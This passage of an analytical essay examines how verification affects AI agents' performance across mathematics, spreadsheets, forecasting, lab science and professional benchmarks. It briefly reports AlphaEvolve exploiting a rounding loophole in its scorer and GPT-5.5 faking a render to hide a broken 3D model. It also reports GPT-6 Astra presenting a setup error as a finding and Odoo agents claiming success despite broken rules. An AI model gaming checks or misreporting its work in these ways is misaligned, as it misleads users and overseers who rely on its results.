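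The model does not have to be right often. If one proposal in a thousand is an improvement, the scoring program identifies it and later proposals build on it. Model calls and scoring use the most resources, and scoring a single program can take hours.

A recent example concerns Ramsey numbers. One problem of this kind is to find the largest possible party at which no three guests all know one another and no 13 are all strangers to one another. Mathematicians had found an arrangement for 59 guests. In *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures*, Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta (2026) used AlphaEvolve to find one for 60, and improved four similar records by one each. A program can confirm that the arrangement contains neither kind of group, but this does not show whether 61 guests are possible.

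AlphaEvolve also found a rule that Google uses to assign jobs to computers in its data centres. Novikov and colleagues report that the rule recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing capacity worldwide. A simulator scored the rule using records of past workloads, so engineers still had to check whether it worked in real data centres.

A long search also finds the weaknesses in its scoring program. In 2025, Tao and his collaborators tested AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. One problem required certain distances between points to be equal, and the scoring program allowed for tiny rounding errors. AlphaEvolve placed many of the points in almost the same spot, so the differences between the distances were small enough to pass as rounding errors. The team had to put considerable effort into writing scoring programs without such loopholes, for example by using exact arithmetic.

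### Spreadsheets

Most office workers already have a program that can recalculate a spreadsheet exactly. An agent may need such a program because the usual Python tool for editing spreadsheets writes formulas into cells without computing them, so the agent can save a workbook whose formulas have never been calculated.

*Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (Dastidar, 2026) tests a loop that closes this gap. Leni, a company that sells an AI business analyst, ran the study on its own product. Claude Opus 4.6 edits and saves the workbook. LibreOffice, a free office program, recalculates every formula, and separate code reads the values back. A small model that Leni trained for this purpose compares the values with the user's request. If it flags a problem, Claude corrects the workbook and the small model checks again. The loop runs at most twice.

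The test used 400 tasks from SpreadsheetBench Verified, where every cell in the answer area must match an expert's file. Claude alone had scored 80.25% on the public leaderboard. With Leni's instructions and tools but no recalculation loop, it scored 89.75%, and the full system scored 91.25%. The loop therefore accounted for 1.5 points of the 11-point gain, or six tasks.

Leni recorded every verdict, which shows why the loop added so little:

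| | Work was right | Work was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier passed it | 357 | 32 |
| Verifier flagged it | 0 | 8, of which Claude repaired 6 |

The verifier never raised a false alarm, but it missed 80% of the errors. LibreOffice calculates exactly, but a language model still had to decide whether the values were what the user wanted. Suppose a manager asks for total sales without refunds, and the agent adds up the whole column, refunds included. Recalculating will only confirm that the addition is correct. Dastidar had not yet sorted the 32 missed errors by cause, so it is unclear how many were of this kind.

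In this test, even perfect detection would probably have helped less than the better instructions and tools did. If the verifier had flagged all 40 wrong workbooks and Claude had repaired three-quarters of them, as it did with the eight, the loop would have rescued 30 tasks, or 7.5 points. The rest of the system added 9.5 points. This is a good reason not to credit an agent's success to its verifier just because it has one.

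This division is only approximate. The version without recalculation already told Claude to check its own work, so some of the 9.5 points may come from self-verification. The score for Claude alone came from someone else's run with a three-line prompt. Two full runs of Leni's system also differed by nine tasks, mainly because of a server failure in the first, and six tasks is a small number by comparison.

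When Claude judged the workbooks it had just written, the loop rescued two tasks, compared with six when the small model was the judge. Each version ran only once, and no other large model was tried as the judge, so the difference could come from the small model's independence, its special training or luck. Leni estimates that a call to the small model costs about a tenth as much as the same call to a leading one.

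The full system gained about 15 points on GAIA, a set of research questions that require many tools. Dastidar attributes about one of those points to checking. These figures are partly based on internal estimates.

### Forecasting

A forecast of a 70% chance of rain tomorrow can be checked against the weather within a day, but a forecast about an election or a war may take months or years to check. Metaculus, a forecasting website, publishes questions with precise rules for deciding the answer, and people later apply those rules. The main difficulties are writing unambiguous questions and waiting for the outcomes.

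One outcome says little about a forecaster, because a 70% forecast should be wrong three times in ten. A common solution is to reward each forecaster according to the logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened. Forecaster A's lead over forecaster B on one question is then:

```
lead = 100 · ln(p_A / p_B)
```

Here p_A and p_B are the probabilities that A and B gave to the actual outcome. On average, a forecaster scores best by reporting the probability they really believe.

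The score is exact but very noisy. Suppose the true chance is 70% on every question, and A always forecasts 70% while B always forecasts 60%. A's lead averages only about 2 points per question, but the gap on a single question typically differs from that average by 20 points. It would take about 350 questions to be reasonably sure A was better.

AI systems have recently caught up with good human forecasters. In September 2026 they took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines that no AI had won before (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, 2026). *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, down from 20 points in spring 2025. On the logarithmic scale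 above, a 20-point lead means that the professionals typically gave the actual outcome about 22% more probability than the bots did, while a 0.26-point lead means about 0.3% more.

As with the bank's loans, the outcome of a forecast is known too late for an agent to revise its answer, but developers can have it practise on questions that already have answers. A practice question is fair only if the event happened after the model's training data ended and the search tool hides pages published after the event. Otherwise, the model may have read about the outcome during training or may find it through a web search.

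Practice also works better for common kinds of question than for rare events. According to Mowshowitz, the Metaculus forecast for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was about 2035 shortly before Alpöge's announcement. In July it had been in the 2040s. When a commentator asked Claude for the chance of a proof within a 40-day window, it answered 0.05%, or one in 2,000. One surprise can't show that such a forecast was unreasonable, and hardly anyone has thousands of comparable questions to test it on.

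### Laboratory science

In a laboratory, the check is a measurement. An automated laboratory can run a closed loop, in which a model proposes a batch of experiments, robots carry them out, instruments measure the results, and the model uses the data to plan the next batch.

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported such a loop in February 2026. GPT-5 looked for cheaper mixtures of cell extract, chemicals and DNA for making a protein outside living cells. Ordinary software rejected any design that the robots in Ginkgo's laboratory could not run. The laboratory then mixed the ingredients on plates with hundreds of small wells and measured how much protein each well produced. Over six rounds, the system tested more than 36,000 mixtures and lowered the cost of a gram of protein from $698, the previous best, to $422.

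Three of the rounds took about two months, or roughly three weeks each. But each round tested about 6,000 mixtures at once, so the laboratory produced a result every five minutes on average. The agent got plenty of data but had few chances to change direction. This setup suits a search through many similar recipes better than a problem that needs one discovery after another.

Some laboratories have shortened the wait for results. In July 2025, Milad Abolhasani's group at North Carolina State University reported on a system that makes tiny semiconductor crystals in a continuous flow of liquid. Earlier versions measured each reaction only after it finished. The new one keeps changing the mixture and measures it every half second, which yields at least ten times as much data.

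These checks are fast because the researchers chose something easy to measure. The protein in the OpenAI experiment glows, so an instrument can measure its quantity from the light. The experiment covered only that protein, so it does not show whether the cheaper recipe works as well for a protein used as a medicine.

Instrument readings also need interpretation, which can go wrong. In 2023 the A-Lab, an automated laboratory in Berkeley, reported that it had made 41 new materials out of 58 attempted in 17 days of round-the-clock work. Software had identified the products from their X-ray patterns. Leeman and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, re-examined the patterns and concluded that the laboratory had made no new materials. The software check had been too lenient, and about two-thirds of the reported successes were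 probably known materials whose atoms were arranged less regularly than the software had assumed.

Most scientists have no such laboratory, and AI may be giving them more ideas than they can test. Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. The scientists said AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving to later stages of research, such as testing and checking.

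The survey records the scientists' impressions, and a longer backlog does no harm if its best ideas are better than before. Still, the survey suggests that scientists face a different shortage from the one in law or marketing. A chemist often knows which experiment would settle a question but lacks the equipment, materials or time to run it.

### How far can other fields copy this?

In each of these fields, people had already put a question into a form they could settle with logic, a program, an event or an instrument. That is why these fields do well on several of Wei's conditions for easy checking. People in other fields would have to find such a question in their own work, and some will find one quickly. A delivery company, for example, can calculate the length and cost of any set of routes, so it could use a search like AlphaEvolve's almost unchanged, as long as its scoring program includes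 traffic and drivers' working hours.

Other fields can copy only part of the method. A law firm could ask several agents to predict the rulings in thousands of past cases and score them, as Metaculus scores forecasts. The scores would show which agent predicts rulings best, but not whether a memo explains the law clearly, mentions the client's other options or leaves out an important ruling.

Stating the question, like building any check, takes work that is worthwhile only if the result is used many times. For the Riemann hypothesis, experts had to vet a few lines once to be able to judge 17 million lines. Google's engineers could likewise use one scoring program for thousands of proposals. Everyday office work rarely allows such reuse, because almost every request has a new purpose.

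## How well do agents do professional work outside software?

Agents can now finish some jobs in minutes that would take specialists weeks, but their work on many ordinary jobs is still unacceptable. Researchers measure this by collecting real tasks from professionals' work, giving an agent the same request and files, and grading the result. Scores have risen so fast that most results from early 2026 are already out of date.

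### Three tests of paid work

OpenAI's GDPval covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US economic output. Professionals built the tasks from their own work, and graders from the same occupation compare a model's result with the human one without knowing which is which. In the first results, from autumn 2025, graders rated the best model's work at least as good as the professional's in just under half of the comparisons. OpenAI later reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 (December 2025) and 83% for GPT-5.4 (March 2026).

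Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on such benchmarks to go along with real usefulness. But the tasks are better defined and more self-contained than most jobs, so even a very high score would not mean that AI could do the whole job.

APEX-Agents, a benchmark from January 2026, consists of long tasks from investment banking, consulting and law that require several programs and are graded with rubrics. *kw-bench* (Salapa, 2026) gives the best agent's score as 24%. That figure is probably out of date, since Claude Opus 4.8 scored well above it on tasks from the same three fields in the VeriHarness experiments.

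A related benchmark, APEX-Accounting, counts a task as solved only if the agent gets it right in all eight attempts. Salapa reports that no model scored above 2.6%. A score this low can come from an agent that usually succeeds, since one with a 63% chance of success on every attempt would score about 2.5% (0.63⁸ ≈ 0.025). Even so, few firms would trust their accounts to an agent that fails that often.

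The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video, audio and data analysis. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that the set has 240 projects worth $144,000 in total, an average of $600 each. In one project, a client wanted the emerald-cut stone in an engagement ring replaced with a marquise cut, and needed a new 3D model and realistic pictures in two kinds of gold. People compare the agent's work with the original freelancer's, and the score is the share of projects on which they judge the agent's work to be at least as good.

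The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out in late 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported a score of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 in July 2026. Hinchcliffe (2026), in *The Looming Labor Cliff*, cites November results from Anthropic in which Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra scored 20.8%.

Better models explain only part of the rise. For the July round, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent a desktop with more than 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours per project. It also added a critic, a separate agent that inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision. The Center found that this improved the results but did not publish how much of the gain came from the critic.

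The Center also tried to replace its human graders with a judge model that opened the files in the right programs and inspected them. It tuned the judge until its grades matched those of people on four earlier models, which had completed 3.3% of the projects between them. On two newer models, the judge accepted far more projects than people did. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.3% for people, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3%.

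One of GPT-5.5's projects shows how an automated judge could go wrong. The client wanted pictures of a redesigned bathroom, made from a 3D model. GPT-5.5's 3D model was a malformed shape without textures, so it faked an attractive picture with an image generator. To notice the fake, a judge has to open the 3D file and look around in it, and agents are especially bad at operating such software. The judge ranked the AI models in nearly the right order, so it may be good enough to compare two agents, but not to decide whether a client should pay.

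### A tax audit in 25 minutes

Salapa built his own benchmark because he thought most others test the wrong thing. In those, an agent writes a memo or builds a financial model from a brief, and someone judges the result. But in an audit or a tax dispute, the work is to find the right number, which already exists somewhere in the records.

In the one task he reports, a fictional bicycle group faces an audit of five years of value-added tax (VAT). Its German manufacturer sells to a sister company, which resells to a customer, but the goods travel only once. Under EU law, only one of the two sales can be exempt from tax, and which one depends on who arranged the transport and which VAT number the sister company used. The group made 1,432 such chains of sales, recorded in three generations of accounting software that link documents in different ways. Some links are only reference numbers that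 people typed by hand, inconsistently.

Salapa planted four kinds of error. In one, the company moved to a new system in mid-2022 and declared eleven invoices twice. In another, which accounts for nearly all the money, a tool introduced in April 2024 treated every sale in a chain as exempt. In addition, 717 documents look like part of a chain but are not. The agent has to find the total underpaid tax (€3,093,692.38), correct 110 returns, and write a two-page memo and a program that classifies new sales every month. A grading program checks all of this and runs the agent's program on new data.

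Claude Opus 5.5 scored 100% in Claude Code and 99.9% in micro-cc, a harness Salapa built. The runs took 25 and 22 minutes and cost just under $6 each. The cheaper DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 54% in the harness OpenCode and 53% in micro-cc. It scored nothing within the two-hour limit in Claude Code and Codex, which their makers designed for their own models.

These are single runs on one invented case, and a memo in the files stated the tax rules exactly. But the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that agents need a ready-made verifier while they work, because these agents had no access to the grader until the end. A careful agent could build its own checks. It could recompute the filed returns from the old bookkeeping entries, and if the totals matched to the cent, it had read the data correctly. It could also question a large difference in a quiet month. DeepSeek could have made the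 same checks. In both of its better runs, it noticed something odd in July 2022, when the company declared the eleven invoices a second time, but did not pursue it.

### Epoch AI tests its own jobs

Epoch AI grades agents by the standards it applies to its staff. The project began in February 2026 with *How close is AI to taking my job?*, in which one of its researchers gave agents some of his regular tasks and they failed all of them. By October, the project had 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

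In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the best two of six models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the criteria on average. They stress that a task scored at 65% is a failed task, since Epoch would send such work back to an employee. The criteria the models met may also have been the easier ones. For example, the models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run.

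In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented the empty answers as an important finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 was asked for a graphic in Epoch's style and given many examples to follow. It made a chart so crowded that it obscured the message, while a designer at Epoch produced a simple one.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the staff standard on any task in the November round. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's general index of AI ability. Two Claude models did reach contractor level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the main findings. They also preferred their own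 work to better work by people.

A model can average 82% and still complete no tasks. If a task had ten criteria and a model met each one 82% of the time independently, it would meet all ten only 14% of the time. Epoch also removes tasks that models have mastered. It dropped basic charts because Fable 5.1 usually gets them right on the first try, and it now partly automates that step. A score of zero accepted tasks therefore covers only the work that is left, not everything Epoch's staff used to do.

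### A coding agent runs a company

In *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?*, Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran (2026) looked more closely at how agents fail. They set up a fictional company in Odoo, a widely used program that records a firm's sales, stock, purchases and staff in one place, and added products, suppliers, prices and delivery times. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 a harness with a single tool, the command line. The agents had a login for the database and short examples of five kinds of record, but no manual.

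In one task, one customer needs 40 office chairs within 7 days for at most $12,000, and another needs 30 within 10 days for at most $9,000. The company must keep a gross margin of at least 25%, may not raise its list price and should spend as little as possible on supplies. Both budgets come to $300 per chair, so a chair can cost the company no more than $225. The agent has to divide the existing stock between the customers, decide how many chairs to build, buy the parts and enter everything as orders.

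Afterwards, a program compared the database with the correct final state. It checked whether the agent had met every constraint, found the cheapest plan, linked each purchase to the sale it was for and followed company policy.

Claude reliably scored above 80% on ten easy tasks, such as picking the cheapest supplier or sending an invoice. Ivanov and colleagues then made the tasks harder, until the hardest involved five or more decisions under five or more constraints, and even people had trouble working out some of the answers without a computer. As the tasks got harder, the agents' plans first became more expensive than necessary, then broke the constraints. GPT-5's plans were as good as Claude's or better, but it scored lower because it made more mistakes operating Odoo.

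Several failures had little to do with difficult arithmetic:

- A policy allowed orders only from American suppliers. Odoo stores each supplier's country, but the agent accepted those with words such as "American" or "Northern" in their names.
- Asked to scrap circuit boards damaged by condensation, the agent decided that they must be in a fridge. It searched for a storage place called "Fridge", found nothing and concluded that someone had already thrown the boards away. They were in the warehouse.
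- A rule said that an employee's days off had to be consecutive. The agent ignored it and scheduled them in pieces.

The agent reported success in nearly every run. Ivanov and colleagues attribute this to uneven feedback from Odoo, which immediately returned an error if the code used a nonexistent field but accepted an order from the wrong country. They suspect that training on code teaches models to consider a task finished once the program runs.

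That explanation is plausible, but some of the missing checks were easy. The agent had the rule and could have listed the country of every supplier on its new orders with one query, but it didn't check them against the rule. Checking whether a plan is the cheapest is harder, because the agent has to compare it with the alternatives. So the experiment shows at least two problems: some of the work is hard to check, and the agent skipped checks that were easy.

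Both models date from 2025, and there were only 20 scenarios. Newer models do this kind of work better, but still not reliably. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested agents in July 2026 in business systems for personnel, customer service and six other areas, and Claude Fable 5 came first with 51%. On Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*, which covers simulated companies, GPT-6.2 Astra leads on personnel tasks with 43.3%.

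### Does weak checking explain the pattern?

If it did, agents should do best on work that a program can grade. The scores show no such order:

| | Work | Grader | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| kw-bench | VAT reconstruction | Program | 100% (October 2026) |
| Artificial Analysis | Tasks in business systems | Program | 51% (July 2026) |
| GDPval | Documents and other files from 44 occupations | Professionals | 83% (March 2026) |
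| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects | People | 41.3% (November 2026) |
| Epoch AI | Research and design | Staff | 82% of criteria, no task accepted (November 2026) |

The table's percentages measure different things and come from different models, so they can't rule out much. Comparing results from a single model is more informative. GPT-5.2 matched or beat professionals in 70.9% of comparisons on GDPval, but in only 2.5% of projects on the Remote Labor Index. People judged the work on both benchmarks, and the agent had no test to run on either. Something other than the lack of an automatic check must explain most of that gap, perhaps the 3D models, videos and sound recordings that freelancers have to produce.

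METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) also compares domains, using time horizons, the task lengths at which models succeed half the time. The best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes for software, competition maths and science questions. Their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen. Yet the main benchmarks of computer use also have automatic graders, which inspect the state of the machine or website afterwards. Horizons for computer use were growing about as fast as those for software.

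METR's horizons are now old, and the method may not carry over to other work. When the Center for AI Safety tried it on the Remote Labor Index, success did not fall as projects got longer, so in these fields a task's length is a poor predictor of whether an agent can do it. Models could produce digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but could not transcribe a piece of music, which a skilled person does quickly.

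In *What UX Tasks Will AI Be Able to Do, and When?* (2026), the design expert Jakob Nielsen argues that AI improves as fast at hard-to-verify work as at other work, but starts later. This version of the verifier hypothesis fits the growth rates better. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose more than sixteenfold in about a year, even though the index has no reliable automatic grader. If this continues, weak checking delays agents in a field but doesn't keep them out. However, part of the rise came from a critic agent, which is itself a kind of verifier, and a percentage that starts near zero can multiply quickly, so we can't tell from the growth where the score will level off.

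#### What nobody can measure

All of these results exclude the work that is hardest to check, because a benchmark needs a way to grade answers. Salapa, for example, left out a real case that specialists had offered him, in which a company wanted to know why certain accounts had turned positive. The record of its bookings was complete, but there was no figure to test an explanation against, and the specialists told him that a model's first answer was as valid as its fifteenth.

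Hong and colleagues likewise note that benchmarks are often limited to tasks that are easy to grade. The choice of fields can narrow them further. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) deliberately cover only fields where they expect the strongest models to be worth their price, such as chip design and finance, and omit government and real estate.

The verifier hypothesis is as hard to test with these benchmarks as Wei's "verifier's law" was. The benchmarks leave out tasks such as advising a client whether to sue or deciding which employee to promote, where the hypothesis predicts the worst results.

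The VeriHarness experiments came close to a direct test, which would keep the task the same and change only the verifier. Always choosing the best of ten attempts would have closed only about a quarter of the gap between Opus 4.8's average score and a perfect score. Better feedback during the work or in training might have closed more of it.

### Other explanations

#### Missing context

An employee knows which customer always pays late and why the company changed its software. Salapa calls his test the "lazy specialist" setting because somebody forwards an email to the agent and walks away. A specialist who stayed could have told DeepSeek that the move happened in July 2022 and that it should look for double entries, which might have helped more than another hour of automatic checking.

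Benchmarks probably understate this problem, because their files contain everything the agent needs. But missing context can't explain most of the failures in Odoo. The suppliers' countries and the location of the boards were in the database, and the rule about days off was in the request.

#### Poor eyesight

Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy. The best five answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right repeatedly and on slightly different versions of a question. Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with these than with text. The 73% partly reflects the choice of questions, because the exam includes only questions that some model had already got wrong.

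Small visual errors add up over a long project, as errors do in any long chain of steps. Poor visual perception also weakens checking, because an agent that can't see that a wall is crooked won't correct it while drawing or reject it when checking. This makes perception and verification hard to separate in design work. Poor perception explains a malformed bathroom better than it explains a badly chosen supplier, since Odoo's records are text.

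#### Scarce training data

Outside software, the internet has plenty of examples of finished buildings, advertisements and legal opinions, but much less about how people made them. This could explain why models handle code better than 3D software. However, none of these benchmarks tests this explanation, because none compares fields that are equally easy to check but have different amounts of public data. The explanation also doesn't fit every failure, since the agent chose suppliers by name even though Odoo's code is public.

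#### Judgement about what matters

Hong and colleagues found that models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that require judgement. GPT-6 Astra could count the empty answers in its experiment, but it did not recognise that 22% of runs returning nothing was more likely to be a mistake in the setup than a discovery.

Models may lack such judgement because of weak checking in training, since it is hard to write a program that rewards a researcher for noticing the important result. Automatic checks would then be the bottleneck even where a better check during the task would change little, and the lack of judgement would not be a rival explanation. But this implies that models should be poor at every kind of judgement that nobody can check on the spot, and they are poor at only some.

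### Good results without a check

*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Before the model sends a message, no program can check whether it will change the other person's mind. The person's replies provide some evidence, but they don't establish whether the model has persuaded them.

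Training could explain much of this persuasiveness. Developers commonly train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, and an answer that people like may well also persuade them. Donations and changes of opinion are easy to count, so a developer could also reward persuasion directly. Training data also contains a great deal of argument, which would help without any reward. The result is therefore evidence against the claim that a model needs a check while it works, but it provides little evidence about whether the model needed one in training.

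Errors also matter less in persuasion than in accounting, because a message can succeed despite a weak argument, while one wrong tax code makes a tax return wrong. Success in persuasion depends on the setting. In an experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), a chatbot that covertly argued against people's views for eight weeks moved their opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single openly persuasive conversation.

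Choosing experiments looks more like the judgement that Epoch found lacking. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) had models design experiments and draw conclusions on eight open-ended AI research tasks, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each task, from a pool of 24 experts. Models' efficiency by this measure has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

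A model can't check beforehand whether an experiment is worth running, but it does learn from the results and uses them to choose the next one. Training feedback is a likely explanation here too. Machine learning experiments usually produce a number, such as a model's score, so developers can reward choices that raise it quickly. Developers also do this work themselves and can recognise a foolish experiment. This explanation would not apply to a field with slow and noisy results, such as marketing.

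Even in AI research, being able to measure results doesn't guarantee that agents will succeed. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, had agents look for a new training technique as good as one that people had recently published and that the models had never seen. The agents spent thousands of dollars on computing time for experiments, but their best efforts achieved only 15% of the published technique's gain. They could test whether an idea worked, but they didn't come up with a good enough one. The test was hard, though, because it compared them with a single technique that had already proved successful, and most human researchers given the same problem might not have found it either.

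## Where are agents used, and what limits their spread?

Usage records show what people let agents do, whereas benchmarks measure ability. Software makes up about half of agent use in one record and less than a tenth in another, partly because the records count different things.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) classified 998,481 tool calls (single actions such as editing a file or sending an email) from the company's public API, which other businesses use to build their own agents on Claude. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. The study led to headlines such as The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

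Anthropic's *How people are using Claude Cowork* (2026) reports a very different mix of uses across 1.2 million sessions from May in Cowork, the company's agent for office work. Business operations, such as combining scattered updates into one report or reconciling spreadsheets, made up 33.4% of the sessions, writing and other content 16.4%, and software development 8.7%.

This doesn't mean that office work overtook software within three months. Programmers have Claude Code, so they have little reason to write code in Cowork. The units also differ, since one figure counts sessions and the other counts tool calls. If agents carried out 9 programming sessions with 50 tool calls each and 91 office sessions with 5 calls each, programming would make up 9% of the sessions but about half of the tool calls. Anthropic warns that its count of tool calls gives too much weight to work like programming,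 in which an agent edits files over and over.

Neither sample covers agents built on other companies' models or shows whether anyone used what the agents produced. Software sorted both samples into categories, and the choice of categories affects the shares. Cowork's list has no separate entry for finance, marketing or human resources, which is probably one reason "business operations" is so large. Legal and compliance work accounted for 1.3% of sessions and customer support for 0.8%, but a company may well run its customer support through the API.

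Even Claude Code, a programming tool, is increasingly used for other work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of sessions spent on writing and data analysis rose from about 10% to 20%, while the share spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%.

OpenAI reports a similar shift in *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026). It says Codex had more than 5 million weekly users in June. About 20% were knowledge workers rather than developers, and their number was growing more than three times as fast as the number of developers. Among business customers, OpenAI counted 108 times as many weekly users in legal roles as in February, 41 times as many in sales and 5 times as many in engineering.

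The 108-fold growth mostly reflects how few lawyers used Codex in February. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, a paper by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues from OpenAI and academia, provides a better comparison by measuring the share of people's AI-generated text that comes from Codex rather than ChatGPT. According to Daniel Vaughan's (2026) summary of the paper's figures for business users, engineers got 26.8% of their AI-generated text from Codex, data analysts 15.2% and legal staff 1.9%. Among those who had adopted Codex, the share was 88.3% for engineers and only 17.6% for legal staff.

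All of these numbers come from companies that sell agents, as Constantin (2026) points out about OpenAI's paper in *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents*. But the numbers consistently show that software is still the largest single use of agents and that other uses are growing faster from a low base.

### Delegating work that no program can check

People delegate some work to agents even though no program can check the result. For example, no test can show whether a blog post is interesting or suits its readers, but Anthropic found in its June 2026 Economic Index that the median Claude Code session that produced a blog post or article contained a single human prompt. In chat and Cowork, the median was 13 rounds of back-and-forth.

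The requests were similar, so the difference came mainly from how people worked. Claude Code sessions also used Anthropic's most capable models far more often, but this explains only part of the difference. On a five-point scale of how much Claude decided for itself, Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher across all kinds of work, and 0.26 points higher when both groups used the same class of model.

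Nobody steered an agent that wrote a blog post from a single prompt, but someone may have read the post afterwards, and a Claude Code user may have put detailed instructions in a file that the harness loads automatically. Mistakes in a blog post also matter less than mistakes in a tax return. The finding is therefore evidence against the idea that people need an automatic check before they delegate, but it doesn't establish how much human checking limits delegation.

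Sales work fits the same pattern. Anthropic (2026) found that the share of API use devoted to sales and outreach, including researching customers and drafting cold emails, at least doubled between November and February. A company that sends a thousand such emails can tolerate a few clumsy ones. The share devoted to automated trading and market monitoring grew just as fast. Mistakes there can cost a lot of money, although prices provide quick feedback.

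### When is human review worth the time?

Suppose a person needs h hours to do a task and v hours to check an agent's version of it, and the agent gets it right with probability q. Assume that the check catches every error, that the person redoes failed work from scratch, and that the agent's own time costs nothing. With delegation, the person spends an average of:

```
v + (1 − q) · h
```

This is less than h whenever q is greater than v/h.

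If a task takes 4 hours to do and 20 minutes to check, delegating it saves time when the agent succeeds more than 8% of the time. If checking takes 3 hours, the agent has to succeed more than 75% of the time. With an agent that is right 90% of the time, the person spends an average of 44 minutes on the first task and 3 hours 24 minutes on the second, including 3 hours of checking that even a perfect agent would require.

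OpenAI measured both times for the tasks in GDPval. *GDPval* (2025) reports that professionals needed an average of 404 minutes per task, and that experts needed 109 minutes to review a model's version. The break-even success rate is therefore about 27%. The table shows how many times faster the work becomes, with a number below 1 meaning that it becomes slower:

| | Model's work preferred | Without review | With review |
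|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 | 0.87 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 | 1.02 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 | 1.12 |

Asking for another draft saves time only if the model is good enough, because the expert has to review every draft. When the expert kept asking until a draft was acceptable, the calculated speed-up rose to 1.39 for GPT-5 but fell to 0.46 for GPT-4o. An agent loop that relies on a person to check its output can easily waste more time than it saves.

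The calculation understates the speed-up in one respect, because experts seldom have to redo a flawed draft from scratch. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculates that if flaws took no time to fix, GPT-5 would make the work 3.6 times faster. Greater accuracy could not raise that limit, because review time sets it. Newer models come closer to the limit. If experts accepted 83% of GPT-5.4's drafts, in line with its GDPval score, and nothing else changed, the work would be about 2.2 times faster.

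#### When the reviewer misses something

Reviewers don't catch every error. Let s be the share of wrong results that the reviewer catches, and c the number of hours that a missed error costs later. Delegation then saves time if:

```
q > 1 − (h − v) / (s · h + (1 − s) · c)
```

If the reviewer catches 80% of errors and each missed error takes 40 hours to fix, the break-even success rate for the 4-hour task rises from 8% to 67% with a 20-minute check, and from 75% to 91% with a 3-hour check. The formula ignores the errors people make when they work alone, so it overstates the success rate agents need in fields where people often make mistakes.

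Lijo avoids this problem by counting only the additional errors. One of his examples is an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who gave consultants a task chosen because AI handled it badly. Those without AI took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5% of them got it right. Those with GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes, and 60.0% got it right. They saved 11.5 minutes per task but made 24.5 more errors per 100 tasks, or about 47 minutes saved per extra error. The AI was worth using only if a wrong answer took less time than that to correct.

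#### How much checking is enough?

A sensible reviewer stops looking for errors when another minute of checking is unlikely to be worth the time. In Lijo's model, this point depends on the average time it takes to find an existing error, the time it takes to repair it and the time lost if it is missed. If these are 5, 10 and 600 minutes, the reviewer should stop once the chance of a remaining error falls to 5/(600 − 10), or about 0.85%.

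The reviewer should spend about 12 minutes checking a result from an agent that is wrong 10% of the time, and about 4 minutes if the agent is wrong 2% of the time. In both cases, 0.85% of results still contain an error after the review. A better agent therefore saves time without making the final work more accurate, until it is so reliable that checking is no longer worthwhile. The exact finding depends on assumptions about how people search for errors, and Lijo did not test it on people.

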